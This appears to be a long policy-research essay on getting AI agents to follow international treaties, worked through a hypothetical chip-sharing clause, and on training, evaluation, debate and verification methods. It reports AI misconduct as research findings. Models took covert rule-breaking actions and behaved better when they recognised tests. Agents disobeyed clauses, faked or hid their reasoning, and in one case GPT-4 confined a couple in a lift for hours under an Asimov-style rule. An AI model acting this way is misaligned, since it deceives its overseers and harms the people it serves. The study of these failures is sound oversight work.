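Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model on a list of written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers potentially harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer against one randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites it. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle,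 and reinforcement learning makes the new model more likely to produce answers like those picked.

A treaty could replace the principles. The judge model would then reward shipments that comply with the 5% clause, without relying on raters who like a well-written memo. This mainly addresses disobedience. However, the process has no step for checking whether a rule applies to the situation, which a treaty-following agent has to do first. Picking clauses at random also separates them from their context. A judge that sees the 5% clause without the annex that explains "net" may reward the wrong number.

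A later method trains a model to consult its rules before it answers, which is quite close to the treaty decision loop. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model the relevant rules, had it write out reasoning that referred to them, and used a second model to discard poor examples. They then trained the model on the remaining examples with the rules deleted from the prompt, so it had to learn to recall them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge was given the answer but not the reasoning, because rewarding good-looking reasoning could teach a model to fake it.

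OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, later used this method to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, in tests that differed from the training examples. Written instructions produced a much smaller improvement in the LARA tests, although the two studies measured different kinds of misconduct. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

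An agent can also consult its rules, reason about them and still do something absurd. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. They put it in charge of a lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for at least sixteen hours of simulated time, on the grounds that the virus was worse than confinement. This followed the rule as GPT-4 interpreted it.

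Developers also have to choose where to put the rules. Kolt and colleagues list the training data, later training, standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and controls on the agent's tools. Developers can easily replace instructions on the day the parties amend a treaty, while changing a trained habit takes another training run. One sensible division would be to train the general habit of consulting the treaty and supply the current text when the agent runs. Training on legal texts alone guarantees little. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that Scale AI has marketed a model called Defense Llama as trained on data that includes the norms of international humanitarian law, but this isn't evidence that the model complies with those norms.

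### Lawyers as teachers

Non-expert raters approve convincing but mistaken answers partly because they can't check them. International lawyers could check more of them, so developers might have lawyers rate answers, write example analyses for training, or review a sample of the agent's decisions. This could improve legal performance and reduce sophistry. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on treaty lawyers' feedback and then measured whether it interpreted treaties better. Maas and Olasunkanmi treat fine-tuning by human experts as an open practical question.

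The agent's answers can also depend on which lawyers are chosen to rate its memos. A trade lawyer might stay close to the wording of the chip clause, while a human rights lawyer might start from the aim of spreading access to computing power. Suppose ten lawyers rate memos, and six of them think that reserves don't count. A memo arguing for 4,000 chips then gets 60% approval, and one arguing for 5,000 gets 40%. An agent trained to maximise approval will learn to argue for 4,000 every time, even though four of the lawyers disagree. Replacing two of the six with lawyers who think reserves do count would reverse its answer.

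It would be better to train the agent to report the split. Developers could have it state *p*, the probability that reserves count, and give it a penalty of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a lawyer who counts reserves and 0 for one who doesn't. With four lawyers out of ten counting them, the average penalty is

0.4(1 − *p*)² + 0.6*p*².

The penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.4, where it equals 0.24. An agent that sided completely with the majority and reported *p* = 0 would get a penalty of 0.4, so it does better by reporting that the experts are divided.

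The resulting *p* still measures the panel's views rather than the law itself. A panel recruited from states rich in chips would probably produce a lower figure. Developers could recruit equal numbers from both sides, mix the specialisms and publish how each group split. If trade lawyers average 20% and human rights lawyers 60%, the agent's users should know, because the overall average depends on how many of each the developers happened to hire.

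### Rewriting an ambiguous rule

If lawyers disagree because a clause is badly written, training the agent more won't settle their disagreement. Luxi He and colleagues tried rewriting the rules instead. They started with real conversations between people and chatbots, and 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles. An interpreter had to decide whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule.

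The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. For yes-or-no verdicts, where *q* is the share of interpreters who find that the reply complied, it is

*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

*H* is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If six of twelve interpreters think that a payment of 4,000 chips complies with the treaty, *H* is 1. If eleven of them do, *H* is about 0.41.

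Twelve different prompts for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, served as the interpreters. Each prompt described a strategy drawn from American legal practice, such as keeping to the dictionary meaning of the words or favouring the rule's purpose. The researchers picked the five rules with the most disagreement and had a smaller model rewrite them. In one version of the method, they showed the smaller model some difficult conversations and kept whichever rewrite produced the least disagreement, for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

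0.8 × agreement + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording.

Agreement is 1 minus the average entropy, and similarity depends on how many characters have changed. The table gives the best rewrites that most human reviewers thought kept the original meaning, along with their average entropy over 5,000 new conversations.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before and after |
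|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | Discourage and oppose them | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and similar rights | Respect them | Don't infringe them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect it | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 → 0.033 |
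| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 → 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but the first three rewrites replace a positive duty with a prohibition. A lemon cake recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but whether it discourages torture is debatable. Some of the disagreement probably disappeared because the new rules require less. The same edit to a treaty could turn a duty to share computing power into a duty not to obstruct sharing. Every agent might apply that weaker duty consistently even if nobody shared any computing power.

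Seven people checked whether the rewrites had changed the rules' meaning. They generally approved the rewrites produced by reinforcement learning, but the prompt-based version failed the check. For example, it rewrote the rule about long-term risks as a demand for a "safety-promoting song or rhyme".

Rewarding similar wording is a weak safeguard for a treaty. Changing "net" to "total" alters only a few letters and would bring the interpreters close to full agreement, but it would leave the contributor 1,000 chips worse off each quarter. The experiment also used one model as all twelve interpreters, which makes agreement easier than between different models, let alone governments. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intention.

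They also point out that vague wording can help legislators agree on a text, since each can support the meaning they prefer. Treaty negotiators do this too. Rule refinement therefore seems more useful for finding ambiguous clauses than for rewriting them. Negotiators could use it to learn that interpreters split evenly over "net", then decide whether to keep the vagueness.

### Telling the agent how to read

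He and colleagues also tried specifying a method of interpretation without changing the rules. They used five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When they specified no method, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

For the five rules with the most disagreement, the researchers tested each of the twelve strategies by giving it to all five models. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the models had no strategy, but the benefit of a strategy depended on the rule. Most strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, only one strategy reduced disagreement overall, and the others increased it.

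The models also tended to read rules broadly when they were not told how to interpret them, so leaving out the method can affect the result. For treaties, developers can put the interpretive rules in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention in an agent's instructions. This might reduce brittleness and make agents from different suppliers interpret treaties more alike. It would probably help less than the simplest strategies in the experiment, because Article 31 leaves more to the interpreter's judgment. He and colleagues did not test the Vienna rules, but their experiment would be easy to repeat with them.

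### Argument graphs

Even when an agent uses the right method, a bad step can be hard to find in twenty pages of prose. An argument graph lists each legal argument separately and records which arguments support or attack which others. A program can then work out which conclusions hold up against the opposing arguments. O'Keefe and colleagues report that researchers have used such graphs to analyse American trade secret law, the ownership of wild animals and the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights.

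Suppose the chip treaty has an extra clause that limits reserves to a fifth of a state's chips. A small graph could contain four arguments:

- **A.** "Net" leaves something out, and an annex contrasts it with "total capacity, including reserves". Reserves therefore don't count, and the state owes 4,000 chips.
- **B.** If reserves didn't count, a state could call all its chips reserves and owe nothing. Reserves therefore count, and the state owes 5,000. A and B attack each other.
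- **C.** A state can't call all its chips reserves, because the treaty limits them to a fifth. C attacks B.
- **D.** The limit on reserves expired last year. D attacks C.

Under a simple rule, the program accepts an argument once it has rejected every argument that attacks it, and rejects an argument once it has accepted one that attacks it. Without D, nothing attacks C, so the program accepts C, rejects B and accepts A, which gives the answer 4,000. If the limit has expired, the program accepts D and rejects C. That leaves A and B attacking each other, so the program reports that the question is open.

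An inspector can see which fact changed the answer, which is hard to see in a memo. Deleting an argument from the graph also shows whether the conclusion depended on it. The method therefore addresses obfuscation, provided that the graph controls what the agent does. If the agent picks 4,000 first and draws the graph afterwards, the graph can hide the agent's real reasons, just as a memo can.

Building the graph is the difficult part. Experts have traditionally done this by hand, which is slow even for one narrow area of law. A language model could instead read the treaty and its records and propose the arguments, and the program would do the logic. O'Keefe and colleagues describe efforts to combine the two approaches as ongoing. A combined system would apply the logic consistently, but mistakes in the model's reading would still affect the result. If the model overlooked the expiry of the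 limit, the program would produce 4,000 without making any error in logic.

The graph in this example also doesn't produce a value of *p*. When A and B are deadlocked, someone still has to judge how much stronger one is than the other before the agent can compare the risk with its limit.

### Debate before a weaker judge

An agent that argues about its own conduct normally has no opponent. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a form of scalable oversight, hoping that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. In the 2,000-chip memo case, the opponent would only have to point out that each chip was out of service for one day.

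Early experiments with debate gave encouraging results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate difficult questions about a text that the judge had not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without any help. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

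Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, training a model to convince people made them worse at spotting its mistakes. The results probably differ because a debate includes a persuasive opponent, which will draw attention to weak points that a persuasive model could hide on its own.

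Debate helps more with some kinds of questions than others. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But they did clearly better with debate than alone only on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, the results were mixed.

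This suggests debate would be more useful for some treaty questions than others. A dispute about what a 60,000-line maintenance schedule contains is much like the tasks where debate worked, because the official hasn't read it and the debaters have. Debate is less promising for a dispute about the word "net", because the official can read the clause too. The experiments also used questions with agreed answers, and a close treaty case may not have one.

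Debate can also fail if both sides miss the same thing. Two copies of the same model may both overlook the annex, leaving the judge to choose between two incomplete arguments. A very long argument can also contain an error that the opponent detects but can't locate in time. Finally, a debate tests a reading before the agent acts, so it doesn't ensure that the agent will ship the number that the winning side argued for.

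### Panels of models

A government could instead ask several models and take a vote. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention debate and voting among teams of agents as possible variants of the decision loop, but they don't test either. The arithmetic is attractive. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

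Real models share many mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

A panel of models might do better by discussing their answers than by voting. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had copies of an early ChatGPT model solve school mathematics problems. A single copy got 77% right, a majority vote got 81%, and copies that read and responded to each other's solutions got 85%.

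*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) later found that discussion can also make answers worse. In some experiments with models of different abilities, accuracy fell as the discussion went on, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one after reading another model's reasoning, apparently because they favoured agreement over challenging the mistake, which looks a lot like sycophancy towards other models.

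For a treaty panel, this could be worse than having no panel. Suppose two models calculate that the state owes 5,000 chips and a third produces a confident argument for 4,000. If the first two switch to 4,000, the official sees a unanimous panel and feels reassured. A simple precaution is to record each model's answer before discussion begins. The official could then see that two of the three changed their answers, and check whether a new fact or argument justified the change. If not, the first vote is probably better evidence.

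### What a sound test would contain

These methods are of little use to the other parties unless someone can measure whether they worked. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish between testing a model alone, testing it inside a larger system, and testing a person who uses the AI. A treaty-following agent needs at least the system test, because its database, tools and standing instructions all affect what it does. If officials approve its memos, they need to be tested using it as well.

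The test cases should be new to the agent, and some should raise the treaty issue during ordinary work without mentioning the treaty. Testers can make several versions of each case by changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the chip case | What the answer should do | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep transfers low" becomes "hold transfers down" | Stay the same | Brittleness |
| The user represents the recipient instead of the contributor | Stay the same | Sycophancy |
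| The order arrives in the other party's language | Stay the same | Bias |
| A note adds that the minister expects 4,000 | Stay the same | Sycophancy or obfuscation |
| A new annex states that reserves count | Change to 5,000 | A fixed answer that ignores the law |

The last row is essential because an agent that always answered 4,000 would score perfectly on the first four. The second row applies only to an agent that has to follow the best reading. For the fourth row, testers should also check whether the agent acknowledges in its trace any influence the note had on it.

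With 40 basic cases, two wordings, two sides, two languages, and versions with and without the minister's note, a test would contain

40 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 640 cases.

Running each test five times to catch random variation gives 3,200 runs. Lawyers would have to agree on answers only for the 40 basic cases and for any version in which a new annex changes the law, so most of the extra work is computing time.

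The test also has to record what the agent did. Suppose it produces these results in 100 cases:

| | Ships the right number | Ships the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the clause correctly | 70 | 15 |
| Misreads the clause | 5 | 10 |

This agent would score 85% on a written exam and 75% on a count of correct shipments, but it both read the treaty correctly and obeyed its reading only 70% of the time. The 15 cases in the top right need better training in obedience, while the 10 in the bottom right may need better legal reasoning or a more complete file. The five lucky shipments are also a concern, because the same misreading could produce the wrong number next quarter.

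O'Keefe and colleagues list seven criteria for judging legal AI, all of which apply here. *Accuracy* is whether the agent gets the right figure. *Robustness* is whether it still does so when the question is reworded or someone tries to mislead it. *Factuality* is whether each claim comes from a source that someone can check, which is a particular worry with retrieval tools. *Comprehensiveness* is whether the memo covers the annex and past practice as well as the clause. *Fairness* is what the tests that swap parties and languages measure. *Understandability* is whether an official can follow the memo. *Transparency* concerns how developers built the agent and how it produced its answer.

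The list is for systems that perform legal tasks, so it doesn't cover whether a system acts on its own advice. Kolt and colleagues call for simulated workplaces in which testers can observe an agent's actions. They also suggest measuring whether the agent asks if a plan is legal and whether it recognises which facts matter legally. They recommend giving people the same tasks, which would show whether 70% is worse than what a foreign ministry achieves today.

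*Treaty-Following AI* warns that agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots. An open-ended task may have many acceptable solutions, and a failure may come from the tools around the model. Testers can partly address this by running the same case with different tools and checking whether the failure recurs.

### Leaked questions and disputed answers

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training text, can raise a score noticeably. Suppose an agent can really solve 70% of a certain kind of case, but 30 of the 100 questions have leaked and it remembers all of them. Its expected score is

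30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79.

A test score doesn't show how many of an agent's correct answers came from memory. Famous treaty disputes are especially risky test material because textbooks discuss their outcomes at length. Changing the names and facts helps, as long as the changes alter the correct answer in some versions. Writing new cases is better, and testers can also compare scores on old and new cases of similar difficulty. An agent that gets 90% on published cases and 70% on new ones has probably seen some of the published ones.

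Marking the tests is a separate problem. Two good lawyers can give the same memo different grades because the quality of legal writing is partly a matter of judgment. For the chip clause, they may not even agree on the right number. A test that treats one lawyer's view as the correct answer will measure how closely the agent matches that lawyer. This would weaken any treaty test, and would invalidate it if the lawyer worked for one of the parties.

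Before testing the agent, testers could have several lawyers from different states answer each question separately, then sort the questions by how much the lawyers agree. Where nearly all of them agree, testers could mark a contrary answer wrong. Where they divide, the agent should get credit for reporting a *p* close to the split and for finding the arguments on both sides. The entropy measure that He and colleagues used could help identify the questions most likely to divide people. Lawyers grading the memos shouldn't know which state the agent works for or whether a person or a machine wrote each memo.

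### When the test becomes the target

Kolt and colleagues worry that developers who train AI systems to score well on tests of legal compliance could accidentally produce systems that break the law in ways the tests don't detect. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an agent might learn to handle an order carefully when it mentions "reserves", but ship too few chips when the paperwork calls the reserves "standby units".

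Kolt and colleagues' main remedy is red-teaming, in which people look for situations where the agent misbehaves. They want the red team to concentrate on cases that the standard test leaves out, and to keep working after the agent goes into use. They also want outside researchers to have access to an agent's instructions and design documents, since a company that evaluates its own agent has an incentive to judge it favorably.

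Agents that recognise tests make all of this harder. A simulated ministry with three employees and one suspicious order probably doesn't look much like a real one. Testers could replay actual orders from past quarters, with the emails and spreadsheets that surrounded them, and compare the results with what the agent does in real use. If the agent sends 5,000 chips in the replay but 4,000 in real use with the same facts, the test score is wrong. But the records of real use belong to the government whose compliance is in question.

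## How much can the wording and institutions of a treaty help?

The parties could include a right to see those records in the treaty. Better drafting could also prevent some of the trouble in the chip case. For example, the negotiators never defined the word "net".

The Vienna Convention rules on interpretation are only defaults. Under Article 31(4), an interpreter must give a term a special meaning if the parties intended it to have one. A state that claims a special meaning has to show that the other parties shared it, so it is safest to write that meaning into the treaty or a later agreement. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest defining terms such as "self-replication" and "steganographic communication" (hiding a message inside innocent-looking text), which have no settled meaning in everyday speech or in international law.

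States can also agree on their own rules of interpretation. For example, they could rank the treaty's provisions to establish which one prevails in a conflict, or have agents read payment clauses literally and safety clauses by their purpose. If the treaty doesn't specify a method of interpretation, the agent's supplier will probably choose one.

### The chip clause, redrafted

A new clause could settle the arguments about "net", reserves and maintenance:

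1. Each party shall transfer 5% of its net computing capacity to the pool every quarter.
2. "Net computing capacity" means the combined rated speed of all AI chips that the party owns on the first day of the quarter, minus the speed of any chips that the joint inspectors have certified as destroyed.
3. "Reserve" means chips that the party owns but does not use. Reserve chips count in full.
4. Chips under maintenance count in full.

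If the state's 100,000 chips are identical, it now owes 5,000. Calling 20,000 of them a reserve doesn't change that number. The memo that subtracted chips under maintenance contradicts the fourth rule.

Speed needs a unit, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal to ban superintelligent AI, has one. Its "H100-equivalent" is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose that half of the state's chips are H100s and the other half run at a quarter of that speed. Its capacity is then

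50,000 + 50,000 × 0.25 = 62,500 H100-equivalents,

and it owes 3,125. If the treaty counted chips instead, the state could send its 5,000 slowest, which are worth only 1,250.

The rule about destroyed chips also comes from that draft, which treats broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify that they no longer exist. The draft's purpose is to track chips, but the rule is harsher in a treaty about sharing them. A state that lost 10,000 H100s in a flood would owe 500 of its remaining chips for the lost ones until inspectors certified the loss.

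The new wording leaves at least one dispute open. Suppose the state sells its 20,000 reserve chips to a company and rents them back. It now owns 80,000 chips, so its agent calculates that it owes 4,000. The recipient demands 5,000 because the state can still use all 100,000. The parties could amend the clause to cover chips that a state "owns or controls". But if the buyer is another party to the treaty, both states would have to count the same chips, one as owner and the other as user.

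A general rule for doubtful cases would help. *Law-Following AI 3*, a blog post with sample terms for an agreement between two AI companies, proposes resolving any ambiguity in favour of more constraints on the agents and their principals. Under that rule the state owes 5,000. However, its agent could argue that "owns" isn't ambiguous, because someone who has sold a chip clearly doesn't own it. The parties would then be arguing about whether there is any doubt. The accepted level of risk in the decision loop is more precise, since it specifies how much doubt is enough.

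### A statement of purpose

If a treaty lists only prohibitions and payments, an agent can comply with the list and still defeat the treaty's purpose. Maas and Olasunkanmi call this danger "governance misspecification" and recommend a preamble or article that clearly states the parties' aims. Stated aims mainly help with legal performance in cases nobody foresaw, and they make some sophistry easier to reject. If the chip treaty declared that each state should share a twentieth of the computing power at its disposal, the sale and leaseback would clearly fail.

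Real preambles usually state more than one aim. Contributors might insist on adding that every state may keep enough computing power for emergencies. An agent could then cite one aim to argue for 5,000 chips and the other to argue for 4,000.

### Making the state answerable for its agents

A clause stating which agents the treaty covers addresses one form of sophistry, in which an agent argues that the treaty doesn't bind it. The clause could name registered model families or individual agents, but a government could then give a forbidden task to an unlisted agent in another department. The broader clause in *Law-Following AI 3* covers every sufficiently advanced agent that a party trains, uses, benefits from or deploys. It also has the parties instruct those agents to assume that the agreement binds them.

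A separate clause could attribute the agent's acts to the state, so that they legally count as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on attribution in 2001, and courts widely accept them as customary law. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs and of those who act on its instructions or under its control, generally whether or not it intended the result. But the Commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi think an AI agent's acts can still meet this requirement, because a person normally deploys the agent and gives it instructions. Other lawyers disagree, which is a good reason to settle the point in the treaty.

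Maas and Olasunkanmi advise against solving the problem by making agents legal persons under international law. Legal personhood would separate the agent from its state and weaken the state's responsibility, the opposite of what the other parties want.

The parties could go further and make each state responsible for every agent operating from its territory, including those of private companies. This would give governments a strong reason to regulate their companies, but a country with a thousand AI start-ups would take on far more risk than a country with none, and might refuse to sign.

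An attribution clause also doesn't establish what happened. Recipients would soon notice missing chips, but a state whose power grid is under attack may not know whether an AI agent is responsible, let alone whose it is.

### A record that agents can trust

To address incomplete files, the parties could keep an authenticated digital record of the negotiations, their later agreements and how each has applied the treaty. Accepting evidence of practice only from this record would also protect agents from attempts to influence training data and from confusing widely repeated commentary with official positions. The record could list reservations and amendments so that each agent can identify which version of the treaty binds its state.

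*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the agents' own decisions could count as evidence of what the treaty means. A single agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, all logged, and the treaty could direct agents to give this practice special weight. Their interpretations would then converge and become harder to manipulate from outside. But they could converge on a mistake, especially if several states use the same model. It would be safer to admit a pattern of decisions as evidence only after officials from each side had reviewed it.

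Authentication shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. A contributor could sign a false chip count, and every agent would accept it as genuine.

The record also can't contain all the other international law that may be relevant to a clause. To keep the search manageable, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an agent could consult one other body of law at a time and stop when it finds guidance. The answer might then depend on where the agent looks first, so it would help if the parties agreed on the order.

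### Published instructions

Parties that suspect deliberate bias could require each other to publish their agents' standing instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have already published some of theirs. Everyone could then see any instruction to favour the government's side, and testers could rerun the agent without it.

Publishing an agent's instructions doesn't reveal what the model learned in training, and a minister can still ask for low transfers in an ordinary email. A military agent's instructions may also contain real secrets. The government could publish only the instructions about the treaty, but the other parties would then have to trust that the secret ones don't contradict them.

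### A tribunal that rules in advance

No treaty text can provide for every case, and the traditional solution is a court. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that a treaty could establish a standing tribunal whose rulings would bind treaty-following agents. The tribunal would deal with incidents and could also rule on hypothetical cases before anything went wrong, which they compare to red-teaming.

The parties might ask, for instance, whether a sale and leaseback removes chips from the count. The tribunal's answer would give all the agents the same ruling, whatever their supplier or language. This should reduce brittleness and bias, and an agent arguing for 4,000 chips would first have to get around the ruling. As rulings accumulated, agents could extrapolate from them to similar cases, such as a sale with an option to buy the chips back. Human judges would remain the final authority, making agents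 less likely to adopt bizarre readings of their own.

Specialised bodies of this kind have precedents. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interprets the main treaty on the oceans and relies heavily on its own earlier decisions. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets up something closer to a regulator, with a division that answers questions from governments and researchers about which research is off limits. Its director-general could change some technical thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but a change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of fifteen states approved it.

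That council also handles disputes. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. This is quick for diplomacy, but if a government's agents make 50,000 treaty decisions a year, they will make almost 700 in those five days. A treaty therefore needs to specify what agents should do until a dispute is resolved.

Tribunals can drift from what the parties intended. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) formally reserved authoritative interpretation to a body representing the member states, but the WTO's panels and Appellate Body came to do much of the interpreting. The United States accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment of new members. In December 2019, the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear a new appeal.

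A tribunal for AI agents could lose support even faster, because a government can delay and negotiate when it dislikes a trade ruling, but its treaty-following agents would apply an unwelcome ruling the same day. The parties could keep the power to overrule the tribunal, but if this required unanimity, a state that gained from the ruling could block the change. A majority vote would avoid that problem, though some states would have to accept interpretations they had voted against.

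Drift in a tribunal's interpretations can also be useful, because it keeps agents from being stuck with the treaty's original text when technology may make parts of it obsolete within a few years. The treaty should provide for the tribunal's collapse, for example by keeping its old rulings in force until the parties replace them.

### Testing each other's agents

If the parties stress-test each other's agents, as Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest, they will need to agree on the pass mark beforehand. Each side could write some of the cases and keep them secret until the test.

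This addresses all four barriers to some extent, because the parties would see how the agent behaves and not just how its government describes it. It also gives them a way to decide whether an agent is law-following enough, which O'Keefe and colleagues say any such policy requires.

However, the test is of little use unless each side can confirm that the tested system is still in use. After the test, a government could replace the model or add a sentence about the national interest to the system's instructions. Inspectors would therefore have to check the instructions, tools and documents as well as the model.

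*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. It assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat these mechanisms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which states declare what they have, inspectors verify the declarations, and enforcement may follow. Its methods for checking that models, data and code comply with the rules depend on an agreed set of evaluations. Joint testing could supply those evaluations, and verification would connect the test results to the systems that states use outside the tests.

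Maas and Olasunkanmi mention several approaches, including comparing a model in use with the approved version and having agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits a sample of their legal judgments. They also point to secure facilities where companies have let foreign governments inspect source code without taking it away. *Law-Following AI 3* proposes a neutral inspector bound by confidentiality. These measures all bring back some of the intrusion that treaty-following agents were supposed to avoid, because inspectors have to examine systems that may do military or intelligence work.

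Updates to an agent make verification harder. The parties could freeze an approved agent, but then its government couldn't fix a security flaw or correct a misreading. They could test every new version, but if the supplier updated monthly, that would mean twelve rounds of negotiation and testing a year. *Treaty-Following AI* also considers using AI research agents to ensure that their successors follow the treaty. These agents might need more access and authority than most governments would grant, and a misaligned agent could use them to do serious damage.

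### Longer treaties and older ones

Because AI agents can read very long documents, treaties could be much more detailed than diplomats have usually made them. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine separate obligations for individual military bases or data centres, clauses that address foreseeable loopholes, and rules that would apply only if a particular technology appeared.

But people would still have to negotiate all of this, and they may be short of time or agree only in general terms. A small foreign ministry might struggle to check a text that a large ministry's specialists had drafted. Even the draft treaty on superintelligence, which is long and quite technical, repeatedly leaves definitions to annexes that nobody has written, including a more precise definition of an AI chip.

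Extra clauses can also conflict with each other. A treaty with *n* clauses has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of clauses, which is 190 pairs for 20 clauses and 79,800 for 400. Most pairs will be unrelated, but if one in a thousand conflicts, the 400-clause treaty contains about 80 conflicts for agents to find and exploit. AI systems could help negotiators look for them, but the negotiators would still have to agree on how to resolve each one.

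Redrafting is far less practical for treaties already in force. Amending one reopens an old bargain, and some treaties have courts or committees that would resist losing power to a new tribunal. Vague wording is also not always an oversight. In the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. O'Keefe and colleagues note that states often regard the scope of this exception as "undefined and largely undefinable". Giving the exception a special meaning for agents would require those states to define its scope.

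A few states could make a side agreement about how their own agents should interpret an older treaty. This would be easier to negotiate, but it couldn't reduce what they owe to the other parties, who might suspect them of trying to escape their obligations.

### What no drafting can cure

An agent can disobey even a clear clause, as many did in the LARA tests. However well the parties redraft the chip clause, such an agent might still ship 4,000 chips if an official asked it to. A treaty also cannot remove random variation or invented authorities, though it can require governments to guard against them.

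Similarly, a clause requiring honest reasoning traces won't stop an agent from hiding its reasoning. The parties could ban agents that reason without readable text, and Maas and Olasunkanmi mention limits on uninterpretable reasoning as a possible treaty subject. A ban would at least leave inspectors something to read, provided they could detect banned systems.

Drafting can't make a government tell the truth either. If a government hides 20,000 of its 100,000 chips from its agent, the agent may interpret every word of the treaty correctly and still ship 5% of the 80,000 it knows about, which is 4,000 chips instead of 5,000.
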